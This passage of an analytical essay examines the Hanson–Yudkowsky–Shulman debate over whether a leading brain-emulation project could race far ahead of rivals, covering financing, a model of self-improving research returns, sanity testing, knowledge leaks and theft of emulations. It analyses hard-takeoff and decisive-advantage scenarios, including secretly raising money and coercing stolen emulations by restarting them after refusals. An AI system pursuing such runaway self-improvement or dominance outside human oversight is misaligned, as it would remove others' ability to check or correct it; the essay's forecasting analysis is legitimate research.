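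### Whether rivals could borrow enough to keep up

Miller accepted that a dollar might do more for the leader than for a rival, but he doubted that this would hold the rival back. He argued that a rival can raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to make a profit in the long run. In the example, a rival that wants 750 engineer-years needs $112.5 million instead of $15 million. The extra $97.5 million is trivial compared with the many trillions of dollars that Hanson thought exclusive rights to cheap emulations would be worth.

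His argument gets weaker as the leader grows. A million engineer-years would cost the leader $20 billion, if the hardware were available at the old price. They would cost the rival $150 billion at the going rate, which would rise because there aren't a million suitable engineers. The rival's expected profit isn't guaranteed either, because once it catches up there are two sellers and the price of emulations starts to fall. Investors might back the first pursuer, hoping that prices would settle well above cost, but they would have less reason to back the tenth unless it had some prospect of overtaking everyone.

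Yudkowsky gave an example of investors being slow to act even when the evidence was public. Warren Buffett had earned unusually high returns for so long that luck could hardly explain them. People could in principle have put hundreds of billions of dollars into his company, Berkshire Hathaway, but it grew mostly by reinvesting its own earnings. A rival that has yet to produce a cheap emulation would have a much weaker track record to show investors.

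Shulman replied to Miller that borrowing depends on law and politics. Lenders have to believe they will be repaid, and a borrower has to be able to approach them without the government finding out and taking the technology. A firm could promise absurdly high interest on a loan to fund an explosive burst of self-improvement. But if it succeeded, he said, its creditors could no longer enforce the debt through the courts and would have to trust it to repay them.

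I don't think this rescues much of the leader's advantage.

A government that took over a promising rival would bring its own money, and Shulman expected it to give the project a large part of the country's server farms. Creditors would be unable to collect only if the project ended up beyond the reach of the courts, and Shulman and Hanson disagreed about whether any project could get that far. A rival that only hoped to become one of several sellers would still have to pay its creditors.

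The leader would have the same trouble borrowing, so Shulman suggested other ways for it to raise money. Its sped-up emulations could produce music, games and books, and the leader could sell these works online through an existing company without revealing who had made them. Or it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server farms, and prove that it had emulations by having a very fast one write a complex text as soon as they asked.

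### What money cannot buy quickly

A rival with unlimited credit would still be short of people who understood its design. If it has 100 engineers and each can train one newcomer in six months, its staff doubles every six months and passes the leader's 750 after a year and a half. An emulation running at fifty times human speed can do six months of study in under four days, and the leader can then copy it as fast as it can find hardware. The rival could save time by hiring the leader's staff, but it would then be paying for the leader's knowledge as well as for labour.

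This advantage depends on speed, which the wage test doesn't guarantee. An emulation that runs at a hundredth of human speed on hardware costing $1,000 a year costs $100,000 per researcher-year. It passes the test but would need fifty years to complete that six-month training. Yudkowsky made a similar point. In a scenario he said he didn't really believe, computers were already extraordinarily powerful, so the first emulations capable of research might run at ten thousand times human speed, and a one-day lead would be worth about 27 years of thought. He said that emulations running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owner no special advantage.

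The rival's position also depends on whether it has a working emulation of its own. Suppose it has one that costs $300,000 per engineer-year, twice the going rate for an engineer. The rival might gladly pay double for engineers it could train in a week and copy, even though it would save nothing on salaries. Running 750 of them would cost $225 million a year, and Miller's investors might well provide that. The leader would then have only a cost advantage, whereas over a rival with no working emulation it would also have a way of training staff that the rival couldn't buy unless the leader chose to sell it.

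### UberTool and Engelbart

Ten days before the argument about costs, Hanson had asked his readers to judge an imaginary company called UberTool. He began by saying that one type of tool "aids" another when people use it to improve the other. Sometimes tools aid each other in a loop, as when better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. If the loop is short and the aid is strong, the tools can improve together very quickly. Such bursts of improvement usually run out, though, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

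UberTool thinks it has found another such set of tools. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. A project that kept its emulations to itself so that they could work on better ones would be following nearly the same plan.

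In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson wrote that the closest real attempt he knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco video conferencing, email and the first mouse seen in public. But according to Hanson, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

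One team is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since it ran out of money. Hanson doubted that more insight would have helped Engelbart much, even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern tools. But nobody can tell how far his team would have got with another ten years of funding.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to follow UberTool's plan, for two reasons. First, Engelbart's tools helped people with typing rather than thinking. If typing takes up only a tenth as much of a writer's effort as Engelbart supposed, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. Second, his team relied on the rest of the world for most of its progress. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could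 take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

An emulated engineer does the thinking, so the typewriter problem largely goes away, but the leader may still rely on outsiders. If 36 rival projects each employ 2,000 people, the leader's 750 engineers are about 1% of the total, the same share as in Yudkowsky's example. At $20,000 a year each, however, the leader could run enough emulated engineers to match all 72,000 outsiders for $1.44 billion a year. Engelbart could not have matched the rest of the computer industry this way. In a field as small as today's, with fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation, 750 engineers would already outnumber everyone else.

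Hanson's small insights would matter for emulations too, since he expected most of the savings in running costs to come from many small improvements. The leader could look for these without customers by testing on its own machines whether an emulation stays sane with less detail. But it would learn much less this way about which jobs emulations do well or how to fit them into an office, and Engelbart's experience is a better guide to those questions. The leader's engineers might also be too alike, since thousands of copies of the same few people would tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes, unlike 72,000 different humans. The leader could add variety by scanning more people, but it would have to pay for each scan and teach each new emulation the design.

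## How research returns change as knowledge and hardware grow

A leader with cheap emulated engineers can put far more work into its design than its rivals, but its gain depends on how much that work still improves the design. Each hardware saving lets the leader run more engineers to look for the next one, but savings also get harder to find. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman tried to model both effects with three quantities and one rule.

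The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that the project has spent on improving its design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware it has, in any convenient unit. The efficiency level, *e*, is the effective number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, so a cleverer emulation counts as more than one. The project therefore has *h* × *e* researchers at work, and each year they add that many researcher-years to the stock:

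ds/dt = h·e(s)

The left side is the rate at which the stock grows, and *e*(*s*) means that efficiency depends on the stock. Shulman holds *h* fixed in the short run and claims that steady doubling requires *e* to be a very specific function of *s*, and a different one for each value of *h*. Much below that, he says, progress becomes very slow, while with ten times the hardware there is "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

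### Solving the equation

Shulman didn't choose a formula for *e* or solve the equation, so the algebra and figures below are a test of his claim and not something he wrote. A simple formula to try is

e(s) = k·sᵃ

where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how strongly efficiency responds to knowledge. One per cent more knowledge raises efficiency by about *a* per cent. To make emulations ten times cheaper to run, the project must multiply its stock of knowledge by 100 if *a* is 0.5, by 10 if *a* is 1, and by only about 4.6 if *a* is 1.5.

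If the stock starts at s₀, the solution for any *a* other than 1 is

s(t) = (s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·h·k·t)^(1/(1−a))

and for *a* = 1 it is

s(t) = s₀·exp(h·k·t)

When *a* is below 1, the stock keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When *a* equals 1, it grows exponentially at the rate *hk*. When *a* is above 1, growth speeds up until the formula gives an infinite stock at a finite date:

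t* = s₀^(1−a) / ((a−1)·h·k)

No real project can have infinite knowledge, so the formula must stop applying some time before that date.

The earlier example, where 100 researcher-years halved the cost of an emulation and the next 100 cut it by only a third, is a case of *a* = 1. If the project had already spent 100 researcher-years beforehand, its stock goes from 100 to 200 to 300 and its efficiency from 1 to 2 to 3. Each researcher-year cuts the cost by a smaller percentage than the one before, but the project has more researchers each year, and the two effects cancel exactly.

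Suppose a project has spent 10,000 researcher-years and has enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers. In their first year, the emulated researchers add about 10% to the stock of researcher-years. The table shows how many researchers the same hardware runs later. All three cases start from 1,000 researchers, which requires *hk* to be 10, 0.1 and 0.001.

| Year | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
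| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,650 | 2,370 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 2,720 | 8,000 |
| 15 | 1,750 | 4,480 | 64,000 |
| 19 | 1,950 | 6,690 | 8 million |

With *a* = 0.5 the project gains 50 researchers a year, so its annual growth rate falls from 5% at the start to about 2.6% by year 19. With *a* = 1 its staff doubles every seven years. With *a* = 1.5 the formula diverges in year 20.

### What ten times the hardware does

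If *h* is ten times larger, the project starts with 10,000 researchers and everything happens ten times sooner. The row for year 10 then describes year 1, with ten times as many researchers in each column. With *a* = 1.5, the divergence moves from year 20 to year 2. With *a* = 0.5, the percentage growth still falls year after year.

More hardware takes a project through the same history faster whatever function *e* is, not just a power law, because *h* multiplies the whole right-hand side of Shulman's equation. He is right that a particular doubling time requires a different function for each *h*. But if efficiency is proportional to knowledge, a project's knowledge will double at regular intervals with any amount of hardware, and more hardware will shorten the intervals. When *e* is a power law, its exponent determines whether growth slows, holds steady or accelerates, while hardware affects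 only the speed.

Growth has a true threshold only if something counteracts it at a separate rate. In a nuclear reactor, this is the escape of neutrons. A neutron in a larger pile has more chances to hit a uranium atom before it escapes, so a chain reaction can sustain itself once the pile is large enough. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would sustain a chain reaction somewhere between the 56th and 57th layers. Shulman's equation includes no comparable loss, so it has no true threshold.

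Knowledge might escape by going out of date. If a share *d* of the stock becomes useless each year, the equation becomes

ds/dt = h·e(s) − d·s

where *s* now has to mean useful knowledge, since the number of researcher-years already spent can't fall. Take the project with 1,000 researchers and *a* = 1, and suppose that 20% of its knowledge goes out of date each year. It adds 10%, loses 20%, and goes backwards. With ten times the hardware it adds 100% and loses 20%. The threshold lies at twice the original hardware. With *a* = 1.5, tenfold hardware turns the same decline into growth that diverges in a little over two years, which is just the jump that Shulman described. With *a* = 0.5 there is still no explosion. The stock settles at the level where new work only replaces losses, and ten times the hardware makes that level a hundred times higher.

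I doubt an emulation project would lose knowledge this fast. A shortcut that works in one version of the design may fail in the next, and human engineers leave or forget. But a project can save its emulated engineers and run them again, and it can always go back to the last good version of its design.

A ceiling on efficiency would also limit growth, but it wouldn't create a threshold by itself. If no design can ever run more than 1,000 times as many researchers per machine as the first one, growth stops there however much hardware a project has. A project with more machines reaches the ceiling sooner and ends up with more researchers. If there are also losses, a small project can get stuck well below the ceiling while a larger one reaches it.

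Human staff create a more gradual threshold, which may be closest to what Shulman had in mind. He wrote that when the hardware base is small, a software improvement adds little to total research power, and diminishing returns may cancel the gain. Suppose the project also employs 2,000 humans. If its hardware runs 100 emulations, doubling their efficiency enlarges the research staff by 5%. If it runs 10,000, the same doubling enlarges the staff by 83%. More hardware therefore strengthens the feedback as long as humans do much of the work. Once emulations do nearly all of it, the feedback is as strong as it can get, and the exponent again determines the shape of growth.

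### Two million researchers

Shulman thought that a government-backed project could run many millions of copies immediately. If the project's hardware would rent for $100 billion a year and an emulation costs $50,000 a year to run, it has two million researchers. If an emulation costs $200,000 a year, about the same as a researcher's pay, the project has only 500,000, and running five million would cost $1 trillion a year. His figure is therefore several times too high for the first day, unless the first emulation arrives after a long hardware overhang. In the earlier case of a thirty-year wait, an emulation costs $6,000 a year, so $100 billion runs nearly 17 million. Otherwise, the project reaches many millions only after the first large cuts in running costs.

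Even two million researchers do as much work in under two days as the project has done in its whole history. The table shows how long each project in the model takes to make its emulations 1,000 times cheaper to run.

| | Starts with 1,000 researchers | Starts with 10,000 | Starts with 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 20,000 years | 2,000 years | 10 years |
| a = 1 | 69 years | 7 years | 13 days |
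| a = 1.5 | 18 years | 22 months | 3 days |

Even with *a* = 0.5, two million researchers find a hundredfold saving in about a year. So with enough hardware, Shulman's argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because growth is very fast at first even if its percentage rate falls over time.

The entries in days are not credible, because the equation treats two million people working for one day as equal to 1,000 people working for five and a half years. It also assumes that a thousandfold saving is possible.

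### How much there is to save

Hanson did expect savings on that scale to come easily at first, but he thought further ones would quickly become hard to find. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could find such savings without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He wrote that claiming to make an emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without knowing how it worked was much stronger than claiming to emulate a whole bird. He added that any technology able to find a thousandfold saving without driving the emulations insane could also upgrade them.

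Hanson replied that he was measuring from a needlessly detailed first emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggests how much unnecessary detail there could be. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes three of the roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year an ordinary $1 million computer could do it |
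|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons in a network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 2068 |
| The cell's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 |

Dropping the chemistry from an emulation would cut the computation needed by a factor of 1,000, and dropping the electrical detail would cut it by another factor of 10,000. On the roadmap's slower hardware trend, falling computing prices would take 19 and 26 years to deliver the same savings. So the thousandfold saving that Yudkowsky found implausible could come from a single step down in detail.

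I think Hanson has the stronger argument about such a step. To find out whether the chemistry matters, engineers can replace the chemical model of a piece of neuron with a simpler one that responds to inputs in nearly the same way, then check whether the emulated person has changed. They need to understand the piece of neuron, but not how the brain produces a thought. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger once the model has been reduced to simple firing neurons. To save another factor of 1,000, engineers might have to replace whole circuits with short programs that do the same job, which would require them to know what those circuits do.

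The number of easy savings left to find depends on how much unnecessary detail the first emulation includes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend finding out which biological details matter in worms, fish and flies before spending heavily on mammals. If the field does this, researchers will have found many of the easy savings before anyone runs a human emulation, and the leader will have fewer left to find. A hurried project with plenty of cheap hardware might skip that work, simulate everything it can measure, and have a lot to cut afterwards. A hardware overhang could therefore mean both more savings to find and more machines to search for them.

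The operation counts probably exaggerate how much money a simpler neuron model would save. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing does. A simpler neuron model needs less memory, but the computer still has to store the brain's wiring and carry signals along it, so a thousandfold cut in operations might reduce the cost by much less.

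In the model, Hanson's forecast amounts to an exponent that starts high and then drops towards zero, producing a burst of improvement that runs out. The extreme case is what Yudkowsky in 2013 called an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, so that millions of copies of a brilliant scientist achieve only slightly more than one. The burst could still be very large. If two million researchers cut the computing each of them needed by a factor of a thousand before further reductions became hard to find, the same machines could run two billion.

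### What other fields suggest about returns

Economists have a more general version of Shulman's rule. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take it from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

*A* is the level of technology, *I* is the research going into it, and θ is a constant. A high β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "fishing out". A λ below 1 means that doubling the research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers are "stepping on toes". The returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β.

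If better technology also increases research effort in proportion, as it does when cheaper emulations mean more researchers, growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when *r* is below 1. Shulman's equation with the power law is the special case in which λ is 1, so *r* equals *a*. In principle, then, one can measure the exponent.

The best-known measurement is discouraging for the leader. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, their measure of research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by only 1.41%. But the two series rose together so closely that Erdil and colleagues reckon the 67 years of data carry only about as much information as three separate observations for estimating λ and β individually. Their test could not even rule out that research effort had no effect.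 The productivity of a whole economy is also very different from the running cost of one kind of software.

Estimates for software are higher. The table gives Erdil and colleagues' own figures.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | not given (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
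| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but each of those four rests on one overall figure for progress and a count of authors who published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues warn that they have too little data to check whether the model fits. Even so, other researchers have used their results. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1.25 as its starting value and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in how fast software gets harder to improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

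Chess has the best data and most closely resembles the job of trimming an emulation. Contributors to Stockfish, a free chess program, propose changes and test them on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues compared the number of tests completed each day with the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency rose through many small gains and jumped suddenly in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. This is roughly the pattern Hanson predicted for emulations, with a few key insights among many minor improvements.

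Their estimate for chess is slightly below 1, but not statistically distinguishable from it. If research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, as in Shulman's model, growth would slow very gradually under their values for λ and β. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the program would still be improving at 56% of its original percentage rate.

Their estimate of λ, 0.39, matters more for Shulman's argument. It means that ten times as many tests speed up progress only about two and a half times. If emulation research behaved the same way, two million researchers would advance about twenty times as fast as 1,000, rather than 2,000 times as fast. In the case where growth holds steady, the two million would take three and a half years to achieve a thousandfold saving, rather than 13 days. The estimate comes from one chess program, which is weak evidence, and it measures research effort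 in tests rather than people. But Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of many fields by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

These figures may be too optimistic for a project that works alone on fixed hardware. Researchers in most software fields had more computing for experiments each year and could borrow ideas from neighbouring fields, and Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of researchers misses both. However, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had brought gains 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware in areas such as chess, Go and SAT solving. Grace regarded these figures as optimistic. If emulation turned out similar, software would account for a third to a half of the progress that brought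 the cost of emulations down to a researcher's wage. That gives some support to Shulman's assumption that human researchers would still be making good progress at that point.

### What extra copies cannot hurry

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that more researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, partly because some research has to happen in sequence, a point Sandberg also makes. He notes that Intel hasn't hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because it expects its best future ideas to depend on ideas it doesn't have yet. He thinks human science in general gains far more from another decade than from many more scientists.

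Yudkowsky offers several explanations, which have different consequences for emulations. If problems have simply become harder, or have to be solved in order, copies face the same limits as people. If the cause is that scientists cling to old theories until they retire, or that funding bodies can't tell which scientists are good, a project with one budget and copies of its best engineers might avoid some of the problem. He leans towards the second kind of explanation but admits the sociology of science isn't his field.

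His example of a large group falling short is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The crowd played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussion forum, which weakens the evidence considerably.

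Yudkowsky points out that none of the players could analyse a position, copy their state of mind to a hundred others who would each explore a variation, and then combine the results in one mind. With emulations, a project could do the copying by saving an engineer who had just understood a difficult fault and starting a hundred copies from that moment. But it couldn't merge the copies without understanding how brains store what they learn. The copies would have to share their findings through reports and meetings, as people do, and several would probably have tried the same idea.

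Experiments also need hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI research as a mixture of thinking and computing. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for computing, adding researchers without more computing for experiments can raise research effort only up to a limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that fixed computing would slow progress, but argues that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. This argument applies particularly well when the researchers are emulations, because their test subjects are emulations too. If an emulation needs half as much computing, the same machines can run twice as many researchers and twice as many test subjects.

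The harder limit is the time it takes to find out whether a changed emulation is still sane. Extra copies can speed up some of this testing. Suppose engineers have 100 possible cuts, each harmless alone, and worry that some combinations do damage. There are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. A project with hardware for two million emulations could test all of them at once, and could run the same test on many copies to catch small losses of skill. But some faults, such as a memory that fades too fast or a slowly deepening depression, might appear only after an emulation has lived with the cuts for months, so running a thousand copies through one day each wouldn't reveal them.

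Running the emulation faster shortens these tests. Suppose each round of changes cuts the running cost by 20% and must be tested for six months of the emulation's own time before the engineers trust it enough to build on. Cutting the cost a thousandfold takes 31 rounds, which would last fifteen and a half years at human speed, about nineteen months at ten times human speed, and eight weeks at a hundred times. With more copies, the engineers could try more changes in each round and perhaps save more than 20%, but each round would take just as long. They could also build on a change before its test was over, at the risk of having to undo months of work.

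The tests raise an ethical problem that could slow them further. In 2008, Yudkowsky called the whole process unethical because it means running people who may go mad and then deleting them. Hanson thought it wasn't obviously wrong to try shortcuts on a willing volunteer, or on oneself. If the volunteers became unwilling, or a government limited what a project could do to them, the engineers would have to make smaller changes and test each more cautiously.

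Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago reactor shows how a few delayed steps can slow a whole process. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a chain reaction come out late, and Fermi's pile couldn't sustain its reaction without them, so its output doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate per generation, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks building new instruments and machines could slow a self-improving AI in the same way, and long sanity tests could slow an emulation project.

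The project can't always avoid delays by running its emulations faster. A faster emulation needs more hardware, and Yudkowsky notes that the speed of a single processor had hardly risen between 2004 and 2013. If the links between processors are the bottleneck, adding processors may not make one emulation think any faster. Miller's first emulation thinks at a tenth of human speed, so 31 consecutive tests, each lasting six months of the emulation's subjective time, would take 155 years.

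## How knowledge reaches rivals

If the leading developer spends six months testing whether an emulation stays sane, a rival that learns the result doesn't have to repeat the test. A list of the shortcuts that drove emulations mad could be worth even more, because the leader may have tried a dozen shortcuts for each one that worked. What the rival learns, and what work it still has to do, would depend on whether its source is a headline, a research paper, a former employee or a stolen disk.

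### What there is to learn

Rivals can learn that emulation works more easily than they can learn anything else about it. A single public conversation with a sane emulation would prove it, and a project that rents out emulated lawyers could hardly hide that they exist. The news wouldn't show rivals how to build an emulation, but it would change how much investors will pay to fund them. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone can emulate a brain with existing methods, and a 10% chance that a particular project would manage it if so. The project then has a 1% chance of success, as in Hanson's scenario. Once somebody else succeeds, its chance rises to 10%, so the investor should pay up to ten times as much, provided that coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first.

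Rivals would want to know how the leader imaged the brain and how much biological detail it put into the model. They could find out from papers and former staff, or guess from job advertisements and equipment orders. If three imaging methods and three levels of detail all look plausible, there are nine combinations. A rival that tries them one at a time, at two years each, will take ten years on average to find the right one. If somebody tells it which to try, it will still need two years to do the work.

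Small cost savings are harder for rivals to pick up. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains that much engineering know-how is too specialised to publish. An engineer who needs it must either work it out, which can be slow and expensive, or ask someone who knows, and the people most likely to know often work for a competitor. Von Hippel found that engineers at American steel mills often answered rivals' questions, mostly when doing so wouldn't lose their employer a serious advantage. An emulation project would guard its best savings more closely. A rival that heard about one would also have to check that it worked in a different design, which could mean repeating the sanity test. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson notes that competitors who share standards and design features can make better use of what leaks.

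Scan data could be the most expensive part of an emulation to produce and, once processed, one of the easiest to copy. Schons expects the data for the first human brain to cost about $100 billion. The raw images would be almost impossible to steal because of their size. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up about 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and a whole brain imaged the same way would take about 4,000 years to copy over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The finished map would be only about one petabyte, assuming 100 trillion synapses and ten bytes for each. It could be copied over the same link in a day or stored on a few dozen large hard disks. A rival who copied it would still need the rules that turn a map into behaviour.

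A working emulation contains the map, the rules and every efficiency gain the project has made. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. A project could sell copies, but it doesn't have to. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies keep their source code private and sell a service instead. Similarly, an emulated lawyer could serve customers from the project's own machines. If it had never studied its own design, customers couldn't learn about the design by questioning it.

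### Why some leads in history were so large

Hanson argued that the greatest leads in history arose where innovations were hardest to copy. The form of life we know seems to have eliminated all trace of any others on Earth. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes rarely cross between species, so better brains could spread only as humans spread. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch, talk to and imitate them. Hanson expected knowledge to leak from emulation projects in the same way, which would limit their leads.

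Britain's cotton industry is a good example of the leaks he had in mind. British law forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in England. Farming fits the argument less well. Ancient DNA shows that migrants from Anatolia brought it to much of Europe and largely displaced the hunter-gatherers, so at least some of its spread seems to have come from farmers moving rather than from others imitating them.

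Yudkowsky objected that competitors can't use some improvements even when nothing is secret. A human, for example, can't use an improved piece of an AI's mind. Similarly, a rival emulation project can't use a trick that makes emulations cheaper unless it has a working emulation of its own. If it does, it may be able to apply the trick within days.

Knowledge also has to leak faster when progress is faster if rivals are to stay close. If output per person grows 2% a year, a country fifty years ahead of its neighbour is only 2.7 times as productive. If an emulation project doubles its efficiency every three months, a rival one year behind has a sixteenth of its efficiency. Knowledge could therefore spread fifty times faster between the projects than between the countries and still leave the projects much further apart. Hanson's argument gives a reason to expect short time leads, but it doesn't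 show that their effects would be small.

### The atomic bomb

Shulman replied that people commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing two examples someone else had raised, Google and the investment firm Renaissance. He added that militaries have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the aim. Hanson answered that he had never denied this and had said only that human projects leak much more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. Both can be right, in which case the argument depends on what a leader could do in a few months.

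Shulman's main example was the Manhattan Project. He thought its secrets were hard to keep from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, and noted that counterintelligence against Germany worked better. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test on 16 July 1945.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but knowledge of the American work reached it much sooner. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan and published the Smyth Report, an official outline of how the project had worked. Soviet scientists therefore knew almost at once that a bomb was possible, which approaches worked and many of the details. Their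 first bomb was a close copy of the American one. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved them only a year or two.

An emulation rival that stole only documents might be in a similar position. It would know which microscopes to buy and how to process the images, but would still have to build a scanning plant and image a brain. A rival that stole a finished emulation would need only computers, which it might already own or could rent. The four-year gap is probably far too long an estimate for this kind of theft.

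Copying could make a secret project easier to guard, because it could be staffed with copies of a few vetted people. Suppose each person who passes vetting has a 1% chance of being willing to leak. With 1,000 different people, it's almost certain that at least one would be. With copies of just ten people, the chance is under 10%, however many copies there are. Shulman suggested that a government could scan people chosen for loyalty, test copies of them exhaustively and restart them regularly from old saved states. Hanson thought a project seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be exceptionally loyal. He also noted that twins fight and that ideological movements split into factions.

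Even perfectly loyal emulations couldn't protect what the human staff already knew. Thousands of people might have worked on the first emulation, and rivals could hire them, so the original approach would probably get out. But if emulations then did most of the work on reducing costs, no human would know the methods behind many of the later savings. Knowledge has always spread between companies when people change jobs, and that could stop just as the leader started to improve fastest.

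### Stealing an emulated engineer

Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union only what he knew, and he could be in only one place. A stolen emulation of an engineer could explain the design to the thief and then work on it, in as many copies as the thief had hardware to run. In the earlier example, a rival that trained its own recruits needed a year and a half to go from 100 engineers to more than 750. With a stolen emulation, the rival could run 750 copies for $15 million a year as soon as it had the machines.

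The thief could also run the emulation as cheaply as the leader does. If it had as much hardware as the leader and did equally good research from then on, it would trail the leader by roughly the time since it copied the file. A leader that had spent five years getting ahead could lose nearly all of its lead in a day.

A stolen emulation of an engineer might refuse to help the thieves. They could lie about who they were, and after each refusal they could restart the emulation from the stolen file, with no memory of the last attempt, and try a different lie or a threat. Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's aims, and treats such loyalty as a protection against piracy. But refusal wouldn't stop the thieves' own engineers from studying the software, whose code and data contain every shortcut that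 lets the emulation run on less computing power, even if nobody has labelled them.

A project can limit the damage from leaks by dividing up its knowledge. An engineer who works on the model of the synapse needn't know how the scanning plant works. But this division makes each engineer less useful and gives up some of the benefit of copying one person who understands the whole design. The size of the emulation file also offers some protection. If the model has to track a hundred times as much detail per synapse, the file grows from one petabyte to 100, and sending it over a 100-gigabit link takes about three months, which gives the project a good chance of noticing.

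A project's secrets become harder to protect as it grows. In Shulman's scenario, the leader's emulations buy much of the world's existing hardware, in several countries, to run copies of themselves. If a project uses 100 computing centres and thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a usable copy from each centre, they have an 87% chance of stealing at least one within a year. A project that stays in a single guarded building is much safer, but it can't rent the extra hardware that would make its research much cheaper than its rivals'.

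### Open or secret development

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that open development is safer than secret development if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. The table shows what this could mean for rival projects.

| | Owners can secure their computers | Intruders can take computers over |
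|---|---|---|
| **Published software** | Many projects can run emulations on their own machines, so theft gains little | Anyone who can break into machines can fill them with emulated workers |
| **Secret software** | The leader stays ahead until its staff talk or rivals repeat the work | The most skilled intruders get the software as well as the machines |

If computers are secure, publishing the code makes it less likely that one project gets far ahead, because rivals can start from the same software. Projects with much more hardware would still have an advantage. If computers are insecure, secrecy keeps the software from ordinary criminals but perhaps not from a large intelligence agency. That could be safer, because fewer groups would have emulations, or it could give the best intruder a lead that nobody else could match.

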